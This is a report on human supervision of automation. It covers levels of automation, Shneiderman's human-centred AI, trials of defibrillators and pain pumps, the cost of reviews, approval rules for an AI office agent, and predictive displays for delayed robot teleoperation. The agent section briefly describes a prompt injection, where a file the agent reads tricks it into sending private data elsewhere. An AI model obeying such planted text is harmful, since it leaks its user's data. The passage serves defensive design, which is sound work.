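# Previewing, selecting, starting and monitoring actions in human-supervised automation

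## What supervisory control is and why it divides an action into steps

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for a machine, watches it carry them out and intervenes when needed. Taking a photograph with a phone is an everyday example. The screen first shows the picture the camera would take, updating it as the user moves or zooms. The user chooses a framing and perhaps a mode, such as portrait or panorama, then presses the button. An ordinary photograph takes a fraction of a second. A panorama takes longer. The user sweeps the phone sideways, watches the picture grow and stops if it is coming out crooked.

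Pilots, nurses and robot operators go through the same steps with more at stake, so this report names each step. A *preview* shows what the system would do, and with what result, before anything happens. *Selection* is choosing one of the available actions or plans without yet starting it. *Initiation* is the separate, deliberate act that starts the selected action. *Monitoring* is watching the action as it runs to notice when it departs from what the person intended, and *intervention* is pausing, stopping, correcting or taking over. The *supervisor* is the person who does all this, whatever their job title.

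The basic reason for dividing an action into steps, rather than using one button for all of them, is to give the supervisor more than one chance to catch errors. Some errors are visible in the plan, and others appear only while the action is running. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Shneiderman (2020) presents the phone camera as a model of good design but also mentions a typical fault, in which the automatic focus settles on a nearby bush instead of the person standing behind it. A user who notices this in the preview can touch the right spot on the screen and correct the focus before taking the photograph. If the user notices only afterwards, the photograph is already spoiled. A blink, by contrast, appears only as the photograph is taken, because no preview can show that the person is about to blink.

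### A supervisor and a staff of machines

The term "supervisory control" is based on an analogy with office life. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a 1983 US National Research Council workshop, compares the operator of an automated system to a manager. The manager gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and summarize the results. The more intelligent the staff, the less the manager has to be involved.

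The report defines supervisory control in a strict sense and a loose one. In the strict sense, a person sets the starting conditions, adjusts them now and then and receives information, while a computer closes the control loop by sensing the effects of its own actions and correcting them, as cruise control does when it holds a car's speed on a hill. In the loose sense, the computer need only turn a person's command into detailed actions, or a mass of data into a digest, even if it never checks the outcome. The two can look identical to the supervisor, who sees and acts only through the computer. This complicates monitoring. For example, if a light comes on when the computer sends a command to a valve, the supervisor may take it as proof that the valve closed.

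Supervisory control ranges from a lift attendant who sees a passenger coming and presses a button to reverse the closing doors, to a supervisor who works through an interface computer that directs many lower-level controllers, each with its own task. Nobody can follow everything that happens in a system as complex as the second, so Sheridan and Hennessy want it to give the supervisor only the information that a decision requires, in the most understandable form, with alerts for conditions such as failures. They also want it to suggest courses of action, or at least to show the likely results of the alternatives, which is an early form of preview. The report describes how the computer can produce one by running its internal model of the process faster than real time to predict what would happen if the operator took a given action.

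### Sheridan's five functions

Thomas Sheridan, the MIT engineer who chaired the workshop, divided the supervisor's work into five functions: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. (The 1984 report uses "instruct" instead of "teach".)

- **Plan:** the operator decides what the computer should control automatically, and when the plant should shut down.
- **Teach:** the operator programs those decisions into the computer.
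- **Monitor:** the operator watches the automatic running and makes small adjustments to set points, the target values, such as a temperature, that the controllers hold.
- **Intervene:** the operator breaks into the automatic control to stop one task and start another, or to deal with an emergency by hand.
- **Learn:** the operator draws on the experience to plan better next time.

Three feedback loops connect these functions at different speeds. The shortest is within monitoring. For example, the operator sees the temperature drift, adjusts the set point slightly and checks again. The middle loop runs from intervening back to teaching, since an operator who has interrupted the machine usually has to give it new instructions. The longest runs from learning back to planning. According to Sheridan and Hennessy, normal operation uses only the short loop, minor faults and routine starts and stops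 use the middle one, and major faults, startups and shutdowns use the long one.

Sheridan's cycle divides the early part of an action less finely than the phone camera example does. Planning and teaching together cover preview, selection and initiation, and teaching the computer to do something counts as the same function as starting it. The cycle also includes learning, which the camera steps leave out. A supervisor who approves actions all day without finding out how they turned out has little to learn from. The five functions remain useful, and researchers have recently adapted them for AI systems that write code.

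How much effort a supervisor puts into any of this depends on trust. Sheridan and Hennessy stress that operators act on how trustworthy they perceive the machine to be, whatever its real reliability. An operator who trusts it too little spends time checking low-level functions and eventually prefers to do the job by hand. Operators can also trust the machine too much. The report cites a 1982 study in which fairly inexperienced operators might hand a task to a computer algorithm even though readily available evidence showed that they could do it better and faster themselves. A closely related mistake is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes without checking it enough.

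### Who decides and who acts

Sheridan's functions describe the supervisor's job but not how much of it the machine should take over. In 1978, Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-level scale for this, which became the most familiar scheme in the field. The levels are easiest to understand through the example of a self-driving car that is approaching a traffic jam while its owner supervises.

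At level 1 the owner works out a detour without help. The car's computer offers every possible detour at level 2, a shortlist at level 3, and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 the car takes the suggested detour if the owner approves. At level 6 the car takes it unless the owner vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 upwards the car takes the detour without asking. The computer always tells the owner about it at level 7, does so only on request at level 8, and decides whether to do so at level 9. At level 10 the computer ignores the owner altogether.

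Levels 5 and 6 correspond to two terms from aviation research. Under *management by consent*, the machine acts only after the person agrees. Under *management by exception*, it acts unless the person objects. If an inattentive supervisor doesn't respond, the machine therefore waits under consent but acts under exception. Consent may not always be safer, because inaction can be dangerous and a person who must agree to everything may start *rubber-stamping*, which means approving routinely without real review.

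A single scale also cannot show when a machine does almost all of one part of a job and none of another. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore split the job into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action and executing the action. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. Endsley and Kaber (1999) divided the job into monitoring the state of the system, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. They defined ten levels of automation by how the person and the computer share these functions, and compared the levels in experiments. One level is called "supervisory control", but this is much narrower than Sheridan's use of the term. It covers only the case in which the computer generates, selects and implements while the person watches and steps in.

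Suppose now that the car lists three detours, the owner picks one, and the car drives it.

| Scheme | How it divides the work | The owner's part |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | One scale of ten levels | Level 3: choosing from a shortlist |
| Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens | Four stages, each with its own degree of automation | The decision; the car gathers the traffic data, analyses it and executes the detour |
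| Endsley and Kaber | Four functions, held by person, computer or both | Selecting, plus a share of monitoring; the car generates the options and implements the choice |

Endsley and Kaber's functions come closest to the camera's steps, since they separate producing the options from choosing among them. But none of the three schemes treats initiation as a separate step, at least when the ten levels are given in the short form that most authors reprint. At level 5, approval both selects the action and starts it. In the other two schemes, the start falls somewhere on the border between deciding and doing. A designer who works only from these schemes could easily build a screen where tapping a detour to select it also sends the car down it.

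### Control and automation as two dimensions

Shneiderman's more basic objection is that the ten levels, which run from full human control to full automation, imply that any increase in automation reduces the person's control. In an interview in The Next Web (2022), Shneiderman said that such levels keep alive "the misguided idea that it is a zero-sum game". Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. In a 2012 report, the US Defense Science Board judged levels of autonomy unproductive as a basis for planning development.

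Shneiderman replaces the line with a square, with human control on one axis and computer automation on the other, and calls the approach *human-centered AI*. Airbags and pacemakers belong in the corner with high automation and low control, because there is no time for a person to act. Piano playing and cycling belong in the corner with high control and low automation, because people want to do these things themselves. Mousetraps and land mines have little of either. For complex tasks that engineers do not yet understand well, the aim is high control and high automation.

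A pump that lets hospital patients give themselves pain relief shows how a design can move around the square. A plain morphine drip delivers a fixed amount and offers neither automation nor control. A machine could vary the dose using data from body sensors, but sensors do not measure how much pain the patient feels. A hand-held trigger lets the patient ask for a dose when they need it, but it creates a danger of overdose. Designers therefore add an interlock, a device that blocks unsafe actions. It typically blocks a new dose for six to ten minutes and caps the total over one to four hours. Shneiderman's preferred version keeps the trigger and the limits, uses machine learning to fit the dose to the patient, and explains to the patient why limits matter. It also connects hundreds of pumps to a control centre where staff can watch for problems.

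Shneiderman sees danger in both excessive automation and excessive human control. His main example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automatic flight-control function, MCAS, relied on a single sensor to measure the wing's angle to the airflow. The user manual did not describe MCAS, and Boeing had not trained pilots to switch to manual override. Two crashes killed 346 people. The danger of excessive human control is less well known, and the usual remedy is an interlock. On jet aircraft, for example, an interlock prevents reverse thrust from engaging until a gauge in the landing gear detects that the plane is on the ground.

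Control and automation may not be independent, though. In the camera, the user controls the framing and the moment, and the software controls focus and aperture. Each function still has one party in charge (or a default with an override), and the "high" score on both axes comes from adding up different functions. This looks much like the division into stages that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had already proposed. Shneiderman (2022), in *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems*, moves in this direction by describing shared control, in which people handle some features and the computer others, and time frames of control. NASA's Mars rovers steer round obstacles on their own while controllers on the ground choose the longer-term destinations. The square is most useful as a reminder that a designer need not give up control entirely. It can't yet be used to measure control or autonomy,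 and Shneiderman's 2020 paper lists objective measures of both among the work still to do.

The same paper offers six interface principles, called the "Prometheus Principles". Interfaces should be consistent, so that people can form, express and revise their intentions. The objects and actions of interest should stay visible. Actions should be rapid, incremental and reversible. Each user action should get informative feedback, progress indicators should show status, and a completion report should confirm that the work is finished. These principles grow out of long practice in interface design. Consistency also comes first in *The Eight Golden Rules of Interface Design*, a 1985 list that Shneiderman, Plaisant and colleagues restated in a 2016 textbook. They write that the rules derive from experience and still need to be validated and tuned for each domain, and the same caution applies to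 the six principles.

Shneiderman's *Human-Centered AI* (Oxford University Press, January 2022) also has a pattern that follows the order of the camera steps. People should see what an action would do before they commit to it, then choose it, start it, and stay in charge while it runs. The visible objects of the six principles support previewing, the progress indicators support monitoring, and reversible actions reduce the consequences when both have failed. The reviewer for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Book Review* (2022) welcomed the book but noted that it repeats many points human-factors specialists had made for forty years. This is fair, but it also supports the pattern, because the steps were used in cockpits and control rooms before anyone applied them to *AI-infused tools*, meaning software whose features depend on AI models.

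### Agents and partners

The pattern assumes that the person acts first. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab questioned that assumption in a series of public debates with Shneiderman in 1997. Maes championed the software agent, a program that "can take initiative because it knows what your interests are", as quoted in Shneiderman's *Human-Centered AI*, an essay for Issues in Science and Technology. According to slides from Krishna's course at the University of Washington, the case for agents rested on personalisation and the growing complexity of systems and data. If people have more to attend to than they can manage by hand, a tool that waits for instructions leaves most of the work undone.

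Maes's *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload* (1994) describes agents that learn by watching their user and attach a confidence to each prediction of what the user would do. Users keep a say by setting two confidence thresholds. The agent acts by itself and reports afterwards if its confidence is above the higher threshold, and makes a suggestion and waits for confirmation if its confidence is between the two. In terms of the ten levels, the agent moves between level 5 and level 7 from one action to the next, depending on its confidence. The weakness is that an agent with high confidence in a wrong prediction skips the confirmation step that would have caught the error.

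Shneiderman replied in *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces* (1997) that computers could not easily infer intentions from vague statements of goals, and that even occasional surprises would make users stop, wonder what had happened and worry about what came next. He added that agent designs rarely let users monitor the agent's performance, and that their promoters usually avoided discussing who was responsible for failures. He also conceded that consulting users before each change would help, but that the interruptions could still disrupt their thinking and annoy them.

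An *AI agent* today is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser, files or a command line. Such agents make substantial progress on loosely worded requests, so the doubt about vague goals is now much weaker, and Maes was closer to right on that point. The questions about monitoring and responsibility have become more serious, because an agent that works for hours from a one-sentence instruction leaves its supervisor far more to check than the 1990s programs did.

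In robotics, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) argue in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that levels of autonomy are an incomplete guide to designing human-machine teams because they take too little account of how the members depend on one another. Assigning each member a separate part of the work overlooks the places where one can do its part only with another's help. In a later paper on what they call coactive design, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) aim for robots that act less like remote-controlled tools or independent automatons and more like interdependent teammates. Shneiderman rejects this outright, arguing that computers are not teammates and that talk of partnership blurs the responsibility that should rest with people.

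The disagreement is smaller when it comes to interface design. Coactive design requires that each party can observe the other's state, predict its actions and direct its behaviour, while Shneiderman wants interfaces to be comprehensible, predictable and controllable. Either list would justify a preview and a stop button. Coactive design adds communication from the robot to the operator. A robot designed this way might halt and ask the operator which of two handles opens the door, or warn that the command it has just received would tip it over. Sheridan's original analogy allows for both, since a good member of staff would do the same, even though a strict sequence of preview, selection, initiation and monitoring does not include them.

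## Deciding which actions need a preview and an approval

A supervisor who had to preview, select, start and watch every single action would have little reason to use a machine. The designer therefore has to decide which actions deserve the whole sequence and which can do with less. There are four treatments to choose from:

- **Full sequence:** the person goes through every step, from preview to monitoring.
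- **Approval only:** the machine describes one action and waits for a yes or a no.
- **Act and report:** the machine acts, usually within preset limits, and informs the person afterwards.
- **Forbid:** the machine cannot take the action at all, though a person may still do it by hand.

Shneiderman says the consequences and reversibility of mistakes should guide design decisions. A designer also needs to know whether a person has time to answer an approval request and can answer it well. The following procedure covers all four considerations.

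1. **Severity.** What is the worst the action could plausibly do, given everything the machine has permission to touch? If no approval could make that risk acceptable, forbid the action.
2. **Reversibility.** Who could undo the action, at what cost, and would anyone notice in time? If undoing is cheap and reliable, let the machine act and report.
3. **Time available.** How long does the action stay useful, and how long does a person need to notice the request, understand it and answer? If the person needs longer, approval is impossible, and the machine must either act and report or leave the action alone.
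4. **Judgement.** Could this person tell a good action from a bad one? If a fact or two would settle it, use approval only. If the person has to see the result or compare alternatives, use the full sequence. If they could not tell even then, their approval protects nobody, and the designer needs a more expert approver, tighter limits or a ban.
5. **Frequency.** How many requests a day would this produce? If there are more than a person can properly consider, set limits in advance and ask only about actions that fall outside them.

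The severity of a harm doesn't determine whether it can be reversed. Shneiderman mentions the "flash crashes" in which high-frequency trading algorithms lost billions of dollars within minutes. Market managers with adequate logs of the trades can often repair that damage. An email sent to the wrong person usually does far less harm, but the sender can't undo the disclosure once the recipient has read it.

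### When there is no time to ask

Airbags, pacemakers, anti-lock brakes, implantable defibrillators and defensive weapons have to act before a person could approve the action. Because their failures can do so much harm, Shneiderman wants all of them to have extremely careful design, extensive testing and monitoring across many users. In effect, people approve the rule the device follows, then check how it has performed.

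A well-documented example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which pulls an F-16 fighter up when it is about to hit the ground. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, 75% of F-16 fatalities occur when an aircraft under control flies into terrain, and the system can prevent 98% of these. The laboratory credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* page counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both organisations have a stake in the system, but some of the cases are hard to dispute. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee who had lost consciousness from the force of a manoeuvre when the system recovered the aircraft, and so could not have answered a request for approval.

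Auto GCAS has to satisfy three requirements, which Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* lists in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions is the system's purpose, but ranking it last makes sense because the system acts without the pilot's approval. Pilots on low-level missions fly close to the ground on purpose, and a system that kept pulling them up would be dangerous and soon unwelcome. Auto GCAS therefore intervenes only when a manoeuvre is necessary to prevent a crash. The pilot also has an override, according to Defence Blog, so a conscious pilot can still stop the manoeuvre.

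### Defibrillators with and without a shock button

Automated external defibrillators, the devices on the walls of stations and offices, allow a direct test of an approval step. The device analyses the heart rhythm of a person in cardiac arrest and determines whether a shock could help. If so, a semi-automatic model waits for the rescuer to press a button, while a fully automatic one delivers the shock by itself. The button lets the rescuer first make sure nobody is touching the victim, but it may delay the shock, and each further minute without treatment lowers the survival rate by about 10%.

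Beckers, Fries and colleagues (2005), in *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons*, randomly assigned 236 first-year medical students in Aachen to the two types of defibrillator, 118 to each. Working alone and without instruction, each student had to treat a manikin in a zipped jacket using a training device that delivers no current. A week later, after a 15-minute lecture, the students repeated the exercise with the same type of device. Hosmans, Maquoi and colleagues (2008), in *Safety of fully automatic external defibrillation*, made the task harder by having a bystander touch the victim's arm. They randomised 176 untrained people and could analyse the results for 150.

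| Measure | Semi-automatic | Fully automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first shock, no instruction (Beckers and colleagues) | 77.5 s | 85.2 s |
| Time to first shock, after the lecture (Beckers and colleagues) | 55.0 s | 59.6 s |
| Rescuer clear of the manikin, no instruction (Beckers and colleagues) | 92.4% | 95.8% |
| Rescuer and bystander both clear (Hosmans and colleagues) | 18% | 34% |

Removing the human step did not save time. The automatic device was slower, partly because it waits three seconds longer than the semi-automatic one needs to charge. Beckers and colleagues suspect that its software and the timing of its voice prompts explain the rest of the difference. In the second session, three students with the automatic device never delivered a shock because the voice prompts confused them and they switched the device off while trying to press a shock button. Users who expect an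 approval step may look for one, so a designer who removes it has to make it obvious that the step is gone.

In the trial with a bystander, over four-fifths of the people using the semi-automatic device shocked the victim while somebody was touching the body, even though the main justification for the button is that it lets the rescuer choose a safe moment. With the automatic device, about two-thirds of cases were unsafe. Hosmans and colleagues suggest that users of the automatic device did better because it gave additional instructions, and because users of the semi-automatic device interacted less with the bystander. If so, better instructions might make the semi-automatic device equally safe without removing the button. *A study comparing the usability of fully automatic versus semi-automatic defibrillation* (Monsieurs, Vogels and colleagues, 2005) found that untrained nursing students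 also made fewer safety errors with the automatic type. The European Resuscitation Council (ERC) cited such results in its 2015 guidelines but cautioned that no human data showed whether results from manikins apply to patients.

Field recordings from defibrillators show how often a shock that needs an operator's approval is never delivered. *Automated external defibrillator and operator performance in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Zijlstra, Bekkers and colleagues, 2017) examined 1,091 occasions on which a device advised a shock, and on 59 of them the patient did not receive one. The operator failed to deliver the shock 33 times and pressed the "off" button eight times. In 17 cases someone removed the device, which full automation would not have prevented. The device's advice was wrong 44 times, but only two of the resulting shocks changed the heart's rhythm. Missed shocks outnumbered inappropriate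 ones by a wider margin in *Performance and error analysis of automated external defibrillator use*, an earlier evaluation from Boston, where 130 of 132 errors left a shockable rhythm without a shock and the other two led to an inappropriate shock.

The shock button guards against wrong advice from the defibrillator, which is rare and seldom does harm, but it also makes it possible for the rescuer to omit a shock that the patient needs. Bystanders cannot judge a heart rhythm. They can see whether someone is touching the victim, but the trials suggest that a button alone does not get them to check. On this evidence, the case for the button is weak when the rescuer has no training, though I would not call it useless.

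### Pain pumps: free requests within fixed limits

The pain pump in Shneiderman's example reverses the arrangement, since the patient starts each dose and the pump may block it. The patient cannot judge how much morphine is safe, so clinicians program that limit into the pump beforehand.

The length of the *lockout period*, the wait that the pump enforces between doses, depends on how quickly morphine works. *Clinical Update on Patient-Controlled Analgesia for Acute Postoperative Pain* (Motamed, 2022) gives a typical setting of 1 mg of morphine per press with a lockout of 5 to 10 minutes. The drug reaches its maximum concentration about six minutes after a dose. Without a lockout, a patient still in pain after two minutes might take a second dose, and then a third, before feeling the full effect of the first. The lockout gives each dose time to work, so the patient has better information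 when deciding whether to request another.

A lockout alone still permits a lot of morphine. At one milligram every six minutes, a patient could take 10 mg an hour for as long as they stayed awake. Many pumps therefore also limit the total dose. *Patient-Controlled Analgesia in ICU* (Califano, Caldonazzo and colleagues, 2026) describes hourly limits that prompt staff to reassess a patient who reaches them. This is a sensible use of nurses' limited attention, because they don't have to approve each dose but still learn when a patient's needs no longer fit the plan.

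The arrangement depends on the patient pressing the button. A patient who grows too drowsy stops pressing, which is a further safeguard, and anyone who presses for the patient removes it. The American Pharmacists Association's *Reassess safe practices to avoid PCA by proxy events* describes a hospital companion who gave a patient seven doses in a four-hour shift. He thought that she could not press the button herself, and he mistook the pump's limit of one dose every six minutes for a recommendation. Of the 6,069 pump errors in a database that Motamed cites, 460 caused harm or death, and 12 of those 460 involved someone other than the patient pressing the button. Califano and colleagues consider the pumps unsuitable for patients with delirium or dementia, who may be unable to understand the device.

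Fixed limits also cannot adapt to a patient who reacts unusually strongly. *Fatal patient controlled analgesia (PCA) opioid induced respiratory depression*, by Fazio and Firestone, discusses a patient on such a pump whom staff found unresponsive at 4:05 a.m. and who died. *A preliminary assessment of vital-signs-integrated patient-assisted intravenous opioid analgesia* describes an experimental pump that measures pulse and blood oxygen, pauses when either crosses a safety threshold, and restarts with a longer lockout. If the lockout is too long, though, the patient gets less relief.

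### What a review is worth

When there is enough time to review an action, a simple calculation can show whether the review is worthwhile. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of a machine's proposed actions are harmful, each harmful action takes 600 minutes to put right, and a reviewer catches 60% of the harmful actions. Each review then saves an average of 0.01 × 0.60 × 600 = 3.6 minutes, so a one-minute review saves more time than it takes. If the reviewer catches only 10%, the average saving drops to 0.6 minutes, which is less than the review takes. A one-minute review breaks even when the reviewer catches about 17% of harmful actions.

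Reviewers also reject actions that were fine. Let each wrong rejection cost 30 minutes of rework and delay. The net value of a review is then:

*harm rate × detection rate × cost of harm − review time − harmless share × wrong-rejection rate × cost of a wrong rejection*

| Harmful actions caught | Harmless actions rejected | Harm avoided | Cost of wrong rejections | Net value after a one-minute review |
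|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 3.6 min | 0 min | +2.6 min |
| 10% | 0% | 0.6 min | 0 min | −0.4 min |
| 60% | 5% | 3.6 min | 1.5 min | +1.1 min |
| 60% | 10% | 3.6 min | 3.0 min | −0.4 min |

A reviewer who still catches 60% of harmful actions but wrongly rejects one harmless action in ten does as badly as one who catches almost nothing. The two rates usually rise together, because a more suspicious reviewer rejects more actions of both kinds. Rejecting every action would prevent all harm but lose nearly 25 minutes per action.

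Reviewing an action is less useful when its harm is easy to reverse. If someone can undo the damage in 30 minutes instead of 600, a review that catches 60% of errors saves about 11 seconds on average, and the machine might as well act and report afterward. Frequency has a less direct effect, because reviewing the hundredth request of the day is as useful as reviewing the first only if the reviewer is still reading. A designer should therefore measure the detection rate under realistic conditions, for instance by planting known errors, rather than assume it.

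An action can be a bad idea even when reviewing it saves more time than the review takes. At 60% detection, 40% of the harm remains, an average of 2.4 minutes per action, and the review adds another minute. An action that saves its user only two minutes isn't worth having under those conditions, and the designer should forbid it or make it safer. Averages are also a poor guide to unrecoverable losses. A company that would go bankrupt over one mistaken transfer should want far more protection than the expected loss suggests.

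### Sorting an AI agent's actions

The same procedure works for AI agents, and it amounts to scaling oversight with an action's impact. The properties to sort by are how much an error can damage, which Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) call "blast radius" in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, and how easily someone can inspect or reverse the action. They point out that two sets of actions that look equally capable can differ greatly in these properties. They also explain why it is a mistake to sort by type of command, for instance by letting the agent click freely but having it ask before it runs code. A click is a simple, low-level action, but it can confirm a destructive operation. A command typed into a terminal is often easier to audit, though a single one may affect many files.

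An assistant that handles office work for a small firm might end up with the following rules.

| Action | What decides | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a file in the project folder | Very frequent, little harm by itself | Act and report |
| Reading stored passwords | Nobody can undo a leak, and the work rarely requires them | Forbid |
| Editing a draft | The user can restore the old version | Act and report |
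| Sending a message | Irreversible once read, but easy to judge | Approval only, showing the recipient and full text |
| Paying a known supplier a small sum | Frequent, with a bounded loss | Act and report, with a limit per payment and per day |
| Paying a new recipient or a large sum | Hard to recover, but easy to check against an invoice | Approval only |
| Permanently deleting a group of files | Irreversible, and a folder's name does not reveal what it contains | Full sequence, starting with a list of the files |
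| Deleting backups | Destroys the means of repairing other mistakes | Forbid |

The rules for payments are modeled on those for the pain pump. A limit per payment would not stop an agent from making 50 small payments in an afternoon, so the daily total needs its own limit, and a person should step in when the agent reaches it.

Even reading, which looks like the safest entry, needs some care. Chen and colleagues note that an agent receives its user's instructions mixed with retrieved text and possibly hostile content. A file might contain text that tricks the agent into sending private data elsewhere. Reading the file is harmless only if the rules for sending and uploading prevent this, so a designer has to consider what actions can do in combination.

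Approval also takes time, during which the facts may change. Chen and colleagues warn that even a short delay between checking the state of a system and acting on it can cause an error. An agent that asks at noon to delete a folder and gets approval at five may delete files that someone added in between. It should check the folder again before it acts and ask again if the contents have changed.

Few of these actions need an answer within seconds, so agents can seldom justify skipping approval for lack of time, as an airbag can. The greater difficulty is the number of requests. A *permission prompt*, an agent's request for approval of one particular action, works as a review only if the user reads it. If the agent asked before reading each file, it would use up the user's attention on the actions where it matters least, and a request to pay a new recipient would then look like all the others.

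## Previewing what a robot, aircraft or medical device will do

A phone camera's preview takes little work, because the screen only has to show what the lens is already receiving. Robots, airliners and surgical devices are harder to preview, because the supervisor needs to see the result of a movement that has not happened yet, and a computer has to calculate that result.

### How a computer calculates a preview

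The computer simulates the proposed action from the machine's current state, such as its position and speed, using a model of the machine and its surroundings. The display shows the path, the final state and any limit the action would violate, for instance by hitting something.

A small robot might have a driven wheel on each side, 0.5 m apart. Its speed is the average of the two wheel speeds, and its rate of turn is the difference between them divided by the distance between the wheels. If a command ran the left wheel at 0.9 m/s and the right wheel at 1.1 m/s for two seconds, the robot would travel at 1 m/s while turning left by about 23 degrees per second. By adding up these movements, a simulation can predict that the robot would end up 1.8 m ahead of its starting point and 0.76 m to the left. If the map shows a rock there, the display can mark the collision before anyone sends the command.

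Previewing is harder when the robot is far away, because it may still be working through earlier commands. *Forming Human-Robot Teams Across Time and Space* (Hambuchen, Burridge and colleagues, 2012) describes a NASA system that uses two simulations to handle this. The first takes the robot's latest report, adds every unfinished command, and predicts where the robot will end up. The second starts from that predicted position and tries out a new command. The supervisor moves a target across a 3D map, sees the path the robot would take to it, and either sends the command or moves the target again. Each new report from the robot updates the prediction.

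A preview like this is trustworthy only if the model is accurate, the data are fresh and the machine does exactly what the display showed. Small errors in the model can have large effects. If the right wheel in the example loses a tenth of its speed to slipping, the robot finishes only 0.34 m to the left, less than half the predicted distance. Designers can avoid some errors by reusing the machine's own software. Hambuchen and colleagues, for example, predicted one rover's path with the same code that its onboard navigation system used to plan it. This guarantees that the preview and the rover plan the same path, but it can't show that the ground is slippery.

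The data can also go out of date. If someone puts down a box after the machine's last report, the box does not appear in the preview.

To do exactly what the display showed, a system needs a *binding plan*, which it executes as previewed or not at all. Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating and controlling robot arm motion intent through mixed-reality head-mounted displays*, used planning software with a random element, so two requests for the same movement would almost never produce the same path. If an arm with such software planned again after the user approved the preview, it could follow a path that nobody had reviewed.

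### Why delay makes operators move and wait

Much of the early work on previews came from people who had to control robot arms over a slow connection. The operator sees where the arm was a few seconds ago, so anyone who keeps steering by the picture tends to overshoot and then correct an error that has already changed. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, found that most operators spontaneously adopted a "move-and-wait" strategy, in which they made a short movement, stopped until the picture caught up, and then made the next one.

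Making a move and then waiting to see its result is effective but slow. A task with six corrective moves and a three-second round-trip delay includes at least 18 seconds of waiting, and the operator also needs time to look at each new picture and decide what to do. The habit is hard to suppress. *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency* imposed delays of up to 2.5 seconds and had to use pacing and a time limit to prevent it.

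Longer delays quickly make the strategy impractical. Penin and Matsumoto, in *Teleoperation With Time Delay*, put the usual total delay for robots in Earth orbit at seven seconds, so the same six moves would add 42 seconds. If the robot were on Mars and signals took 20 minutes each way, the moves would add four hours.

### Predictive displays

A *predictive display* lets the operator see the predicted effect of a command before the delayed video shows it. *Review of Teleoperator Research* (Sheridan, 1984) describes a version that draws a computer-generated outline of the robot arm over the video. The operator's control signals go to the real arm and to a computer model of it at the same time. The outline responds at once and shows where the arm will appear in the video after the delay. If the operator stops moving for one full round trip, the outline and the arm in the video should coincide.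 The operator can use this pause to check the model, because a remaining gap means the prediction is wrong.

Sheridan reports that the display reduced completion times by 50 to 150 percent at delays of one to three seconds. No task can become more than 100 percent shorter, so these figures probably express the time saved as a share of the shorter time. If so, the display cut completion times by between a third and 60 percent. The same year, Noyes and Sheridan reported an improvement of over 70 percent in tests of such a display on simple manipulation tasks. The effect was large, but its exact size is unclear.

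*The phantom robot* (Bejczy, Kim and Venema, 1990), from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), replaced the outline with a detailed graphic of the arm. The operator moves this phantom without delay, and the real arm follows later. In a preliminary experiment with a simple tapping task, the phantom significantly improved performance while the arm was moving freely. Bejczy and colleagues concluded that general three-dimensional tasks would need two views or a stereoscopic display, because a single flat image does not show depth well. *Advanced operator interface design with preview/predictive displays* (Kim, Schenker and colleagues, 1993) used four camera views. Operators at JPL in California controlled an arm at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland that replaced a module in a simulated satellite repair. They could align a tool to within about 5 mm, with a varying delay of up to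 several seconds.

*Every Move You Make* (Cardinaels, Ramakers and colleagues, 2026) compares different kinds of information that a predictive display can provide. In the experiment, 24 novices drove a simulated robot across moon-like terrain with a delay of 2.56 seconds, the minimum for a signal to reach the Moon and return. Each person drove with delayed video alone and with three additions to it: a timeline of commands on their way to the robot, a line showing the predicted path, and a shaded band around that path, wide enough to include the worst deviation that slipping and rough ground could cause.

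| Display | Mean time | Mean number of pauses | Mental demand (0–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed video only | 198.5 s | 7.8 | 13.2 |
| With command timeline | 204.2 s | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| With predicted path | 138.3 s | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| With worst-case band | 184.8 s | 6.7 | 9.3 |

The predicted path cut the mean time by 30 percent and was the only addition that made people significantly faster. Each extra pause was associated with about four more seconds of driving time, well above the 2.56-second delay itself. The timeline did not help because people still had to work out where the robot would go.

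More surprisingly, many people found the band too broad to steer by, although it made the task feel easier than video alone. One participant ended up watching mainly the middle of it. The band showed more accurately what might happen, because the path assumed perfect grip and the simulated robot did slip. Over 2.56 seconds, the slightly wrong path was evidently good enough. It may not be good enough for longer predictions, where errors have more time to grow, or for a supervisor judging a risk, and another participant did find the band useful for seeing whether the robot might hit a rock.

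Supervisors can also use predictions to plan ahead. In a 2010 field test near Flagstaff, Arizona, Hambuchen and colleagues drove rovers from Houston with a ten-second delay. Excluding stretches interrupted by weather or lost GPS signals, the rovers covered 8.7 km in 8.65 hours, with destinations about 50 m apart. The team calculated, but did not test, that stopping at each destination to wait and plan would have taken 12 hours. They assumed that each of the roughly 174 stops would add ten seconds of delay and 60 seconds of planning. If those assumptions are right, six-sevenths of the time saved came from choosing the next destination while the rover was still driving, which would be useful even without a delay.

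Some tasks still required waiting. When a rover had to dock with a charging station, where a small error could cause a collision, the supervisor went back to short moves and pauses. In a 2011 test with a 100-second delay, the system could predict how the robot would move but not what it would find. Geologists therefore could not queue camera movements, because they had to see each picture before deciding where to point the camera next.

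### Previewing a robot arm through a headset

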